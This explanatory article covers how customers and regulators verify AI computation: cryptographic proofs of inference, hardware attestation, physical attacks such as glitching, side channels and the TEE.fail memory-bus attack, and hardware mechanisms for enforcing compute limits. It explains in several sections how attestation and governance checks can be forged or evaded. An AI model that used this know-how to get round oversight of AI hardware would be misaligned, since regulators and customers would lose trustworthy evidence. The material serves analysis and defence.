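A cryptographic proof lets the customer check a computation without repeating it or trusting the machine that did it. The operator first commits to the weights and the intermediate values, often with a hash tree like the one described above. It then shows that these values satisfy the model's equations.

Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, in which each result is a long sum. A procedure called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds by sending random challenges. An operator who lies about the sum would have to guess the challenges to avoid being caught. Functions that are awkward to write as equations go into tables, and the operator proves that every value it used appears there. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing about the weights or other private data.

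Fast proof systems do their arithmetic modulo a prime, so a prover could pass off a wrong sum as correct. For example, 100 equals 3 modulo 97, the prime in the toy register. To rule this out, Solberg's system, Sable, uses a prime of about 2^31 and sets limits on every quantity.

Proofs have become much faster. Xia and colleagues collected figures for several systems but warn that differences in hardware and security level prevent direct comparison. This table combines their figures for zkLLM and Attestable with Solberg's for Sable and FlashProve.

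| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | One A100 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | One H100 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 111 | One H100 |

FlashProve, from Anthropic, handles by far the largest model, although each token uses only 16.15 billion of its parameters. By default, its proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but checks only the token that follows. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Sable checks every generated token and the seed.

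Sable proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. That is 41 to 50 times as long as calculating the tokens takes, whereas the hardware designs add a few percent. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one CPU core.

Sable also reduces accuracy, because it proves an exact integer version of the model instead of the floating-point original, whose results aren't reproducible enough. When both versions always choose the most likely next token, the integer version of Qwen2.5 agrees with the original 86.3% of the time. The integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The operator has to serve the integer version to its customers for the proof to apply to the model they use.

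Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would be enough to reveal a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights.

Training still takes much longer to prove. Xia and colleagues report that one step of a limited kind of fine-tuning takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Instead of proving each step, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. This doesn't show how the developer trained the model, but the proving time doesn't grow with the length of training. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the estimated time is 131 seconds for 512 tokens, added up from tests of separate operations on artificial data.

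### Whom each method asks the customer to trust

| Method | Extra cost | Whom or what the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-signed run | About 3% to 5% in the GuardNN and ITX studies | The chip's maker, its factory and its resistance to physical attack |
| Recomputation | Up to one more run, or a small sample | The second party and its hardware, or at least one honest provider |
| Fingerprints | Small for the operator; the checker needs the model | The checker, and a tolerance too tight for useful cheating |
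| Cryptographic proof | 41 to 50 times the original run in Sable | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |

With every method, the customer also needs to know the right hash for the weights, because an operator can run the wrong model and still produce a valid proof of that computation.

Neither recomputation nor a proof identifies the accelerator that did the work, so identifying it still requires a key inside the chip.

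The methods work well together. An accelerator could sign the hashes of every run with little overhead, and the operator could not later change its account of what it had run. The customer could then pick a few runs at random, have them recomputed or proved, and compare the results with the signed hashes. A dishonest chip maker could still falsify the signatures, but it would risk exposure each time the customer checked a run.

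## What physical access can undo

A signed report can be trusted only if the signing key stays secret, and the operator has physical possession of the hardware that holds it. The protections described so far stop software from reading keys and rewriting registers, but someone with physical access can disturb a check while it runs, read a secret from the chip's storage or emissions, or watch the data the chip sends to external memory.

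### Which attacks the makers claim to resist

CHIPS Alliance assumes that a physical attacker can reach every pin, connector and port of the chip that contains Caliptra. The attacker may measure voltages, record radio emissions and sound, heat the package above 100 °C or pour liquid nitrogen over it. The threat model excludes attacks that require removing the package lid.

| Design | Physical attacks within the maker's threat model | Physical attacks outside it |
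|---|---|---|
| Caliptra | Measuring or disturbing the closed package | Opening the package |
| Nvidia's confidential GPUs | Reading or altering traffic between CPU and GPU | Opening the package to probe its wiring or memory |
| Intel's SGX and TDX | Copying encrypted memory once | Watching encrypted memory as it changes, or putting old data back |

AMD goes further than Intel and puts physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP, its technology for confidential virtual machines.

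Nvidia stops at the package for a practical reason. Gu and colleagues note that modern GPUs have dense layers of wiring and protective material, so an attacker who opens one is likely to destroy it. The package also contains the GPU's memory, where the GPU works on unencrypted data. A server's main memory, by contrast, is on separate modules that anyone who opens the case can reach.

For similar reasons, CHIPS Alliance prefers a root of trust inside the main chip to a separate one on the board. A reasonably skilled attacker can bypass a separate one by tampering with its connections. CHIPS Alliance also concedes that a physical attacker can easily defeat any firmware update or recovery mechanism. Such an attacker can always disable a machine, so the aim is to prevent false reports.

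### Disturbing a check

A processor checks a signature by comparing values and branching on the result. An attacker who briefly disturbs the processor's power supply, clock or surroundings can make it take the wrong branch and run firmware it should have rejected. This attack, called fault injection or glitching, can succeed even when the signature scheme, ROM code and fuses are all correct.

CHIPS Alliance's main defence for the ROM is to make critical decisions more than once. Suppose a disturbance defeats a single check once in 1,000 attempts. If the ROM repeats the check and the failures are independent, both checks fail together once in 1,000,000 attempts. At one attempt a second, the average time to success rises from about 17 minutes to more than 11 days. But one disturbance can last long enough to affect both checks, so the failures may not be independent. Even if they are, an operator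 who owns the chip may be able to keep trying for 11 days.

Repeating a check doesn't help if both checks use the same wrong input. If a disturbance makes the chip read its fuse counter as 3 when the counter holds 4, every check will accept version 3, which the chip should reject. CHIPS Alliance therefore calls for error checks on some fuse values, including the hashes of the firmware keys, before the chip uses them. For the version counter and the debug state, its threat table lists only environmental monitoring, which uses sensors to detect abnormal conditions such as a sudden change in voltage.

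Sensor limits must be wide enough that ordinary variation in a busy data centre doesn't shut down healthy accelerators, but narrow enough to detect a short disturbance. How well the sensors work also depends on the finished chip, so two products with the same Caliptra design could differ in their resistance to glitching.

### Reading a secret from the chip

A fuse has to keep its value without power, so an attacker has unlimited time to examine it. CHIPS Alliance lists fuse analysis as an attack for experts and recommends shielding the fuses. The shielding is an extra precaution, since the attack involves opening the package, which is outside Caliptra's threat model.

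Caliptra also encrypts the secrets in its fuses, but this helps only while the decryption key is secret. PT SWARM's *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* concerns a similar scheme at Intel, where all chips of one generation use the same key to encrypt their security fuses. Once that key leaked, the encryption no longer protected any chip in the generation, though an attacker would still have to read each chip's fuses separately. A maker can't replace a key built into the hardware of chips it has already sold, but it can use a different one in the next design.

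Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia burns the H100's identity key into fuses that only the SEC2 processor can read. This access rule keeps the key from the GPU's other processors, but not from someone who reads the fuses without using a processor.

An attacker may also learn a key without opening the chip. A circuit's power use, timing and radio emissions vary slightly with the data it processes, and careful measurements of these side channels during signing can reveal the key. Caliptra's key vault prevents firmware from reading a key, but the signing circuit still has to use it, so side channels may still expose it.

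The usual defence is masking, in which the chip splits a secret into random parts and never handles it whole. With the toy register's arithmetic, the secret 57 could be 20 + 37 for one signature and 90 + 64 for the next, since both sums leave a remainder of 57 when divided by 97. Either part alone is random and reveals nothing. An attacker who measures both parts and combines many measurements can still recover the secret, so masking makes the attack harder without ruling it out. It also takes more circuitry and time. In its threat table, CHIPS Alliance says only that Caliptra has "SCA protections" (SCA stands for side-channel analysis), so a buyer would need laboratory measurements of the finished chip to know how strong they are.

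### Keys that the chip doesn't store

A chip with a physically unclonable function (PUF) doesn't need to store its key. The PUF uses tiny manufacturing differences that nobody, including the maker, can control or copy exactly. In the most common kind, the chip switches on a block of ordinary memory and reads it before writing anything. Each memory cell tends to settle at 0 or 1 depending on small mismatches between its transistors, so the block produces a pattern specific to that chip. The chip derives its key from this pattern at every start-up, so there is no key for a microscope to find while the power is off.

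The pattern is not perfectly repeatable. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) lists noise, temperature, voltage and ageing as causes of changed bits. If each of 256 cells has a 1% chance of starting with the wrong value, all 256 are right in only about 8% of start-ups (0.99^256 ≈ 0.076). A single wrong bit would give a completely different key, so the chip needs error correction. If ageing changed more bits than the correction could handle, the chip could no longer reproduce the key that identifies it.

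A PUF also protects the key only until the chip derives it. After that, the key is in a working circuit and side channels apply as before. The PUF itself can also leak. One study in Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi's survey found that electromagnetic signals from a PUF based on oscillating circuits revealed information about its output.

PUFs are already common in small devices, but a signing chip meant to withstand its own owner is a harder project. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes a four-year research programme to build one. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment.)

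### Watching external memory

Server CPUs encrypt a confidential virtual machine's data before sending it to the memory modules. Intel's method is deterministic, so the same data at the same address, under the same key, always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can't decrypt that value directly but can tell when it appears again. If a block of memory only ever holds "yes" or "no", it has only two encrypted forms, and someone who learns what one of them means can read every later answer.

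Intel (2026) explains the resulting limits in a technical paper on memory protection. The paper describes two modes, and the stronger one stores a short cryptographic check value with each 64 bytes of data.

| Protection against a physical attacker | Standard mode | Mode with check values |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Partial | Partial |
| Detecting altered data | None | Partial |
| Detecting old data put back | None | None |

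Intel expects both modes to provide all three protections against software. Against a physical attacker, "partial" secrecy means the encryption works if the attacker sees each encrypted value only once. Check values don't improve secrecy, because they detect changes to data and observing data doesn't change it. They also lack the version number described in the previous section, so old data still matches its old check value.

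The check values take up space that the memory would otherwise use for correcting errors, so an operator who uses them gives up some reliability. Programs can add random data to a block each time they write it, which makes repeated values harder to recognise but uses more memory.

Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers had version numbers and a hash tree, but it could protect only a small amount of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that Intel dropped those protections on servers to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

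### TEE.fail

TEE.fail (Chuang et al., October 2025) showed that someone who controls a server's software and can attach equipment to its memory connection can recover secrets from confidential computing on current Intel and AMD processors. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on theirs, which was mostly second-hand, and consider it within a hobbyist's reach.

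The property that failed was the secrecy of encrypted memory under repeated observation, which Intel had never promised. The consequences differed by maker.

| Maker | What the researchers obtained | What they could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | The key that certifies a machine's attestation keys | Sign false CPU reports that verifiers accept |
| AMD | Signing keys from a program in a confidential virtual machine | Sign messages as that program |
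| Nvidia | No key from the GPU | Present a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own |

The Intel key came from a machine with the security status "UpToDate", the best available, so a customer would have seen no warning in the resulting reports. According to the Ritual developer's essay, the researchers also made one report with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified with that status.

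TEE.fail forged the CPU's attestation report but did not break the GPU's root of trust. The GPU's keys stayed in the GPU, and the report it signed accurately described that GPU. With the false CPU report, the researchers could claim that a confidential virtual machine was running the software that binds the CPU and GPU reports together, when it was not. They ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, with no hardware protection while Nvidia's attestation passed.

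A company that had uploaded its model to such a machine would have handed the model to the operator. The risk extends beyond the cryptocurrency networks where several of the demonstrations were set. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* points out that companies also use trusted execution environments to train proprietary AI models.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. A thief would need access to a guarded data centre and control of the right server, both of which the operator already has.

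### How Intel and AMD responded

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats Intel's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Intel told the researchers that an update can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope.

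Memory integrity protection does help against a different attack, Battering RAM, which other researchers disclosed weeks before TEE.fail. The attack used equipment on the memory connection of older Intel servers to redirect memory addresses, which allowed it to read and write protected data. Intel (2025) says that the mode with check values, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, adds protection against this type of attack.

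AMD has responded differently to different physical attacks. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* gave a vulnerability number and a "medium" severity rating to a flaw that could let an attacker overwrite protected data when a memory module misreports its size. AMD declined to issue a fix for a later attack of the same family that required access to the motherboard. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* disclosed that a physical attack might let someone run their own code on the AMD Security Processor, which manages SEV-SNP. AMD also called this attack out of scope, but it had already released firmware fixes, the first in November 2025.

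A vendor may still fix a weakness it calls "out of scope", so customers should ask whether firmware can fix it. AMD lists a "platform info bit" beside the fixes for its server processors, presumably so a verifier can tell whether a machine has them.

Intel and AMD can fairly answer that they published these limits in advance and expected data centres to supply guards and locks. Chuang and colleagues object that many applications use this technology to avoid trusting the operator. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, formerly of Google, who thinks that removing the host from the trust boundary was a bad goal from the start. Glaze thinks the technology is valuable because it makes it too expensive to force a cloud company to disclose its customers' data. On that view, TEE.fail changes little for customers of large cloud providers but a great deal for anyone who relied on attestation to do business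 with an operator they had no other reason to trust.

### How one leaked key affects other machines

An operator who wants to fake attestation reports for 1,000 servers needs to extract a key from only one of them. Whoever holds the key can sign any report with it, and the signature doesn't reveal where the work is running. The false reports can therefore come from any computer, including one with no confidential computing hardware.

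When machines share a secret, an attack on one can also expose data from the rest. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private programs, gave every participating machine the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a different key from the protected program on one machine and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's private data. They did not have to extract the machine's attestation keys.

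A company that places its model with several operators runs a similar risk. Adding operators makes answers easier to check, but it also makes a leak more likely. If each of 20 operators independently has a 2% chance of leaking the model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

### Revocation, new identities and lists of known machines

As with a stolen GPU key, revoking the certificate helps only after someone discovers the leak. A verifier that keeps records might detect one machine's identity appearing in two places at once, but an attacker who used the key sparingly would avoid this.

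Installing new firmware doesn't remove the weakness that exposed the key. It also doesn't change the machine's identity. In Intel's certificate specification, the platform identifiers stay the same across security updates, so customers can use them to list the machines they do or don't accept.

An owner can also give a machine a new identity. On Intel servers, a factory reset creates a new platform identifier. Caliptra's design allows something similar using random bits from the owner, although the vendor-certified identity remains. A new identity helps only once the attacker no longer has physical access to the machine, since the same attack would work on the new key. The old key also still works with any verifier that hasn't been notified of the change.

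Lists of registered machines deal with that last problem. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. The owner or its delegate signs the statement, not Intel. A verifier then proceeds as follows:

1. It checks the CPU's attestation report as before and reads the platform identifier.
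2. It looks for an ownership statement with the same identifier and checks its signature and dates.
3. It passes the owner's name to the customer, who decides whether to trust that owner with the hardware.

A key extracted from a server in someone's garage would fail at the second step, because no cloud company has signed for that server. After a factory reset, statements about the old identifier no longer match the machine. Issuers cannot revoke an individual statement, so Bronk and colleagues advise them to keep validity periods short. Intel's own tool defaults to five years, which would leave a customer exposed for up to that long if a cloud company sold a server and nobody replaced the statement.

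The scheme is new, and the first version of the tool, which Benny_Intel announced in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, could extract platform identifiers but not yet produce signed statements. The Ritual developer knew of no equivalent for AMD's processors. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that particular machines are where their operators say they are. This works without the CPU maker's help but is slow, since somebody has to check every processor.

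According to the essay, every network affected by TEE.fail that published a response either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so afterwards, rather than waiting for these schemes to mature.

An ownership statement identifies the company with physical access to a machine, but that company can still open its own servers. If it extracted a key from a registered machine, it could issue false reports with a valid statement of ownership. To detect this, a customer would need evidence of the hardware's physical condition, either from an inspection or from something like a sealed enclosure that reacts to being opened.

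## Using roots of trust to verify rules on AI development

A company that rents an accelerator can choose an operator with little reason to attack its own machines, but a regulator has to check whichever developers the rules cover. If a law or treaty limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, the party with the strongest motive to falsify the record also owns the chips, controls access to the building and can spend a year working on a chip in a laboratory. A state in that position may also have the equipment to open the chip's package and alter its circuits.

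*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) divides potential cheats into three groups. Companies mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks, which a well-designed secure boot can address. Well-funded groups can also buy the tools for glitching and side-channel attacks. States can edit individual chips with ion beams, but Ansari considers doing this to thousands of chips economically implausible. A back door inserted at the factory is the more serious threat, because it would affect a whole production run.

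The cost of attacking each chip helps the regulator only if every chip has its own key and has to report separately. TEE.fail showed that one extracted key can sign any number of false reports. But if the regulator has a list of chips and expects a report from each, that key can fake reports for only one chip on the list.

Ansari therefore argues that the hardware should show evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, but need not be unbreakable. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that the right standard depends on what the owner promises. Evidence of tampering is enough for claims about past use, because an inspector can check for it later. A promise about future use needs hardware that disables the accelerator before the owner can get around the rule. Otherwise, an owner who no longer minds being caught could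 tamper with the hardware and keep using the accelerator.

### What the chip has to remember

Each proposed check depends on a value that the owner would like to change.

| Check | Stored value | What the owner could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed count of computation | A total that can only rise | Hide part of a training run |
| Record of a training run | Hashes of saved weights, programs and data | Substitute a different history |
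| Expiring licence | The licensor's public key and the remaining allowance | Keep running after the licence ends |
| Location check | The device's private key | Have another machine answer from an approved place |

Caliptra's PCRs would not be enough for the first three, because they lose their contents when the power goes off. Fuses keep their contents, but they are a poor way to count operations. An accelerator that performs 10^15 operations a second and burns one fuse for every 10^21 would burn a fuse about every 12 days, so 128 fuses would last four years. But if the chip kept the count between fuses in ordinary memory, an owner could avoid ever burning one by cutting the power every 11 days.

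The chip therefore needs non-volatile memory that the owner can't reset or replace with an old copy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) lists secure memory among the components such checks need, along with counters that only go up, secure meters, clocks and a secure power source. The survey grew out of an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, and it sets out open research questions rather than test results.

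Petrie and Aarne ask for a large non-volatile memory that can hold months of logs and a secure one that can be used to detect changes to the large one. They estimate that each accelerator might produce 10 kilobytes of log a second, or about 78 gigabytes in 90 days. Like a PCR's event log, this log needs no separate protection as long as the secure memory holds its hash.

Licences also need a record of time. In one design that Ansari describes, small blocks across the chip each hold a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and a block stops its part of the chip when its allowance reaches zero. Each block has about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 leaves enough room for protection against glitching and side channels. Petrie and Aarne point out that an allowance measured in work done also lets an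 owner leave chips idle and save usage for later. A secure clock would prevent this.

### The flexHEG proposal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* introduces the most developed design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. This design places a second, much simpler chip, the guarantee processor, between the accelerator and everything outside, and seals both chips in an enclosure that reacts to tampering. The guarantee processor reads the data and instructions going in and out, checks them against a rule, and signs a claim such as "this model used less than a given amount of computation", without revealing the exact amount or the model's design.

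Rival states can inspect a small open-source processor more easily than a whole GPU. Using such a processor also lets them treat the accelerator as a black box, so a back door in the accelerator's own attestation firmware would matter less.

Counting the computation behind a model is harder than it sounds, because thousands of accelerators exchange results. Suppose accelerator 1 performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to accelerator 2, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each device kept one running total, accelerator 2 would return a total of 3,000, accelerator 1 would add its own 2,000 again, and the count would come to 5,000. Petrie and Aarne instead have each guarantee processor keep a separate entry for every accelerator and update it by taking the larger value:

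log[s] = max(log[s], received[s])

Here, s is the accelerator that did the work. Both devices end up with entries of 2,000 and 1,000, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

An owner could still disguise the results of one run as fresh data for the next. Petrie and Aarne suggest accepting large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has examined it or it is at least, say, three months old. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run, a developer who wanted 10^27 would need ten runs in sequence. Petrie and Aarne count ten waits, or 30 months, though ten runs have only nine waits between them.

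The count also depends on the accelerator reporting its own work truthfully. The guarantee processor could check this by recomputing a random sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to match one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip for these checks.

In one proposal, the preferred place for the guarantee processor is the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and can be swapped for one from a different manufacturer. But the data that GPUs in one server exchange over NVLink doesn't pass through the network card. To check that data, the card would have to read the GPUs' memory directly, and Nvidia's confidential mode, which protects customers from the operator, currently blocks such reads by third-party devices.

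The enclosure is the less certain half of the design. Its walls contain a fine conductive mesh, and cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance or capacitance, which the device can detect. The device then erases its keys and, if the rules require it, destroys the accelerator, for example by discharging large capacitors into it. Makers of cryptographic processors have used such enclosures for decades, but an accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

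### How long it would take

| Change | Existing chips? | Petrie and Aarne's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Software in a trusted execution environment | Yes | Quick to deploy; can document past use but can't prevent other use; weak against physical attack |
| New firmware | Yes, if the maker signs it | Could require licences; a voltage glitch may defeat the signature check |
| Added or replaced parts | Yes | Two to four years if integration is straightforward |
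| Circuits built into the accelerator | No | 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the maker starts work |

The last figure adds a rough guess of one to four years to change all the leading designs to an estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace old ones, based on the research group Epoch AI's data on Nvidia's sales. If makers began in January 2027, unmodified chips would stop mattering for frontier development between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. Ansari cites a separate estimate of five and a half to eight years.

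Ansari also rates 20 proposed mechanisms for governing AI hardware, based on a review of literature published from 2022 to 2026. The ratings use a four-point scale adapted from engineers' technology readiness levels. Where sources disagree, Ansari takes the more cautious view.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Physical inspection; recognising training workloads in a cooperative cloud |
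| Near-term | Software location checks; chip registries; attestation with commercial hardware |
| Requires research and development | Computation counts on the chip; proofs of training; flexHEG claims; hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval |

The mechanisms that a treaty needs most are among the least mature. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, but the literature supports the low rating for computation counts. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them.

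Demand from AI companies may bring some of this hardware sooner. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe what a laboratory would need to protect its models from the most capable states, which they picture as spending up to $1 billion on one operation. Their draft requires each accelerator to:

- support remote attestation, and authenticate other accelerators, without relying on the host;
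- accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and check a signature on all other code before running it;
- keep its keys in a store that the host can't reach;
- protect its computing cores and memory from tampering, as well as its root of trust.

Buyers would test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The draft is written as additions to NIST's standard catalogue of security controls. It is based on nine months of workshops and research, with about 100 engineers and security specialists on the technical side, and aims to ensure that laboratories can reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues find that Nvidia's Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU and its threat model excludes physical attacks.

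An SL5 accelerator would give a treaty inspector much better evidence than current chips do. But the standard is designed to protect the chip's owner from attackers. All code needs a signature, and the owner decides which code to sign, so a developer that owns its chips could approve a forbidden training run as easily as a permitted one. An inspector would still need a trustworthy log of what ran.

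### Location checks and US law

Location is the easiest of these claims to check with existing chips. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after t seconds gives

distance ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres. An owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. The chip's own signing time counts too. GuardNN's processor took 4.8 milliseconds to sign, which would add 720 kilometres to the limit unless the server knew to subtract it.

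A study that Ansari cites estimates that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. However, the check locates the key, not necessarily the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it in a small computer in an approved data centre, which would respond in place of a chip on another continent.

US lawmakers want location checks to stop the smuggling of restricted chips to China. Eight members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democrat who once designed chips as a physicist, had also proposed stopping unlicensed chips from starting up. TrendForce says that this would be technically harder than tracking, and that Google already tracks the location of its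 own AI chips. But Google has no reason to deceive its own tracking system, so its experience is little evidence that tracking would work against smugglers.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes this version, under which periodic inspections alone could satisfy the requirement, without signed replies. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner could move chips before an inspection if its date is predictable.

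CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that prohibits features able to disable a chip without due process. Under such a rule, a chip's failure to respond could trigger an investigation but couldn't itself disable the chip.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and says that working prototypes already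 run on H100s. A prototype on a cooperative owner's H100 shows that the timing works, but it doesn't test the harder case, in which the owner attacks the key.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. It includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a Bloomberg report, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Bloomberg had reported that Congress was likely to pass them within days. The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 9 December, because both chambers still had to hold final votes (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026).

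### Hidden chips and divided workloads

A signed log covers only the chips that produce one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists secret manufacture and large stockpiles of unmodified chips among the ways to evade the scheme. Its proponents answer that inspectors could count and register each advanced chip as it leaves the factory, because few factories make them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen could make chips in the most advanced classes. That answer gets weaker as more countries learn to make such chips, and it doesn't address chips bought before the register began.

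Detection might not have to be perfect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a simple model in which states keep to an agreement if cheating gives them at most a 75% chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating at those limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. These values are almost equal, so a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 5% would have a reason to cheat.

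Developers can also divide a large run into pieces that each stay under a limit. Ansari gives the example of the language model BLOOM, whose 5.8 × 10^23 training operations would fit into 58 runs of 10^22. The pieces need not run in the same building, since start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. If all the pieces ran on flexHEG devices, flexHEG's log would connect them, because each result comes with a record of its history. The log would also show if a developer had trained a large model and used its answers to train a smaller one, provided the log came with those answers.

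Owners may also try to disguise AI training. Classifiers have recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but Ansari found no systematic test against owners who were trying to hide it. A guarantee processor that recomputes samples would be harder to fool than a classifier that looks for typical patterns of power use. Neither method would reveal the owner's intentions, because a model that searches software for weaknesses performs the same computation whether its user plans to repair them or exploit them.

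### Control, privacy and trade

Whoever signs the licences can switch off another country's accelerators. Ansari calls this a political objection and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no power to disable a reactor remotely. Today's accelerators make the problem worse, because the maker alone signs the firmware and certifies the keys. Petrie and Aarne propose that a guarantee processor accept new rules only with signatures from a set number of parties. If the rules required signatures from four of five governments, no single government could impose a change or block one. This protects only the governments that hold a key, and the others would have to trust them.

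FlexHEG can also run without the power to enforce rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that this version would give states no coercive power they lack today. That seems too strong, because a state could use reliable information about what a rival is training to put pressure on it. Still, this version would remove the off-switch that importing countries have most reason to fear.

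An off-switch also gives attackers a new target. A thief with the licensing keys could keep banned chips running, and a false tamper alarm could destroy expensive hardware. The flexHEG design keeps the tamper circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Some safeguards conflict. A permanent fallback mode would reassure owners that nobody could disable their chips completely, but the authorities couldn't fix a flaw in it without the owners' cooperation.

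A signed yes-or-no claim reveals little about a model as long as the answer is yes. After a false alarm, a developer might have to choose between exposing its work and appearing to have broken the rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead show that a different, harmless workload triggers the same alarm. This would prove that the check makes mistakes, but not that it made one in this case.

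O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable checks could let companies sell to countries that might otherwise face export bans. They concede that governments would need extremely high confidence before lifting existing controls. Buyers may also prefer chips that don't report to anyone. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by speeding up the growth of a rival's chip industry. A country with its own chip industry can leave the guarantee processor out of its chips.

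### Why one proposal uses six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computation follows the rules and checking that nobody is hiding other computation. Evidence from the chip is best suited to checking declared computation, while an inspector looking for hidden computation needs evidence that doesn't come from the suspect's chips.

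| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The most detailed record of what ran | An untrusted supplier or a flaw in the chip |
| Taps on the network between chips | A record from devices that both sides have vetted | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of the total work done | Needs trusted computers to analyse the results |
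| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of hidden sites or false records | Staff may be few or loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence of undeclared data centres | Other countries may be unable to check it |

Suppose a data centre's signed logs record its accelerators as idle for a third of the month, but its power meters record a full load throughout. An owner who has extracted the signing keys can forge the logs, but would also have to falsify the readings from the meters, which another party built and sealed. If the owner moved the extra work to a secret site instead, the logs and meters would agree, and neither would reveal it. A technician who had installed the machines there could still report it.

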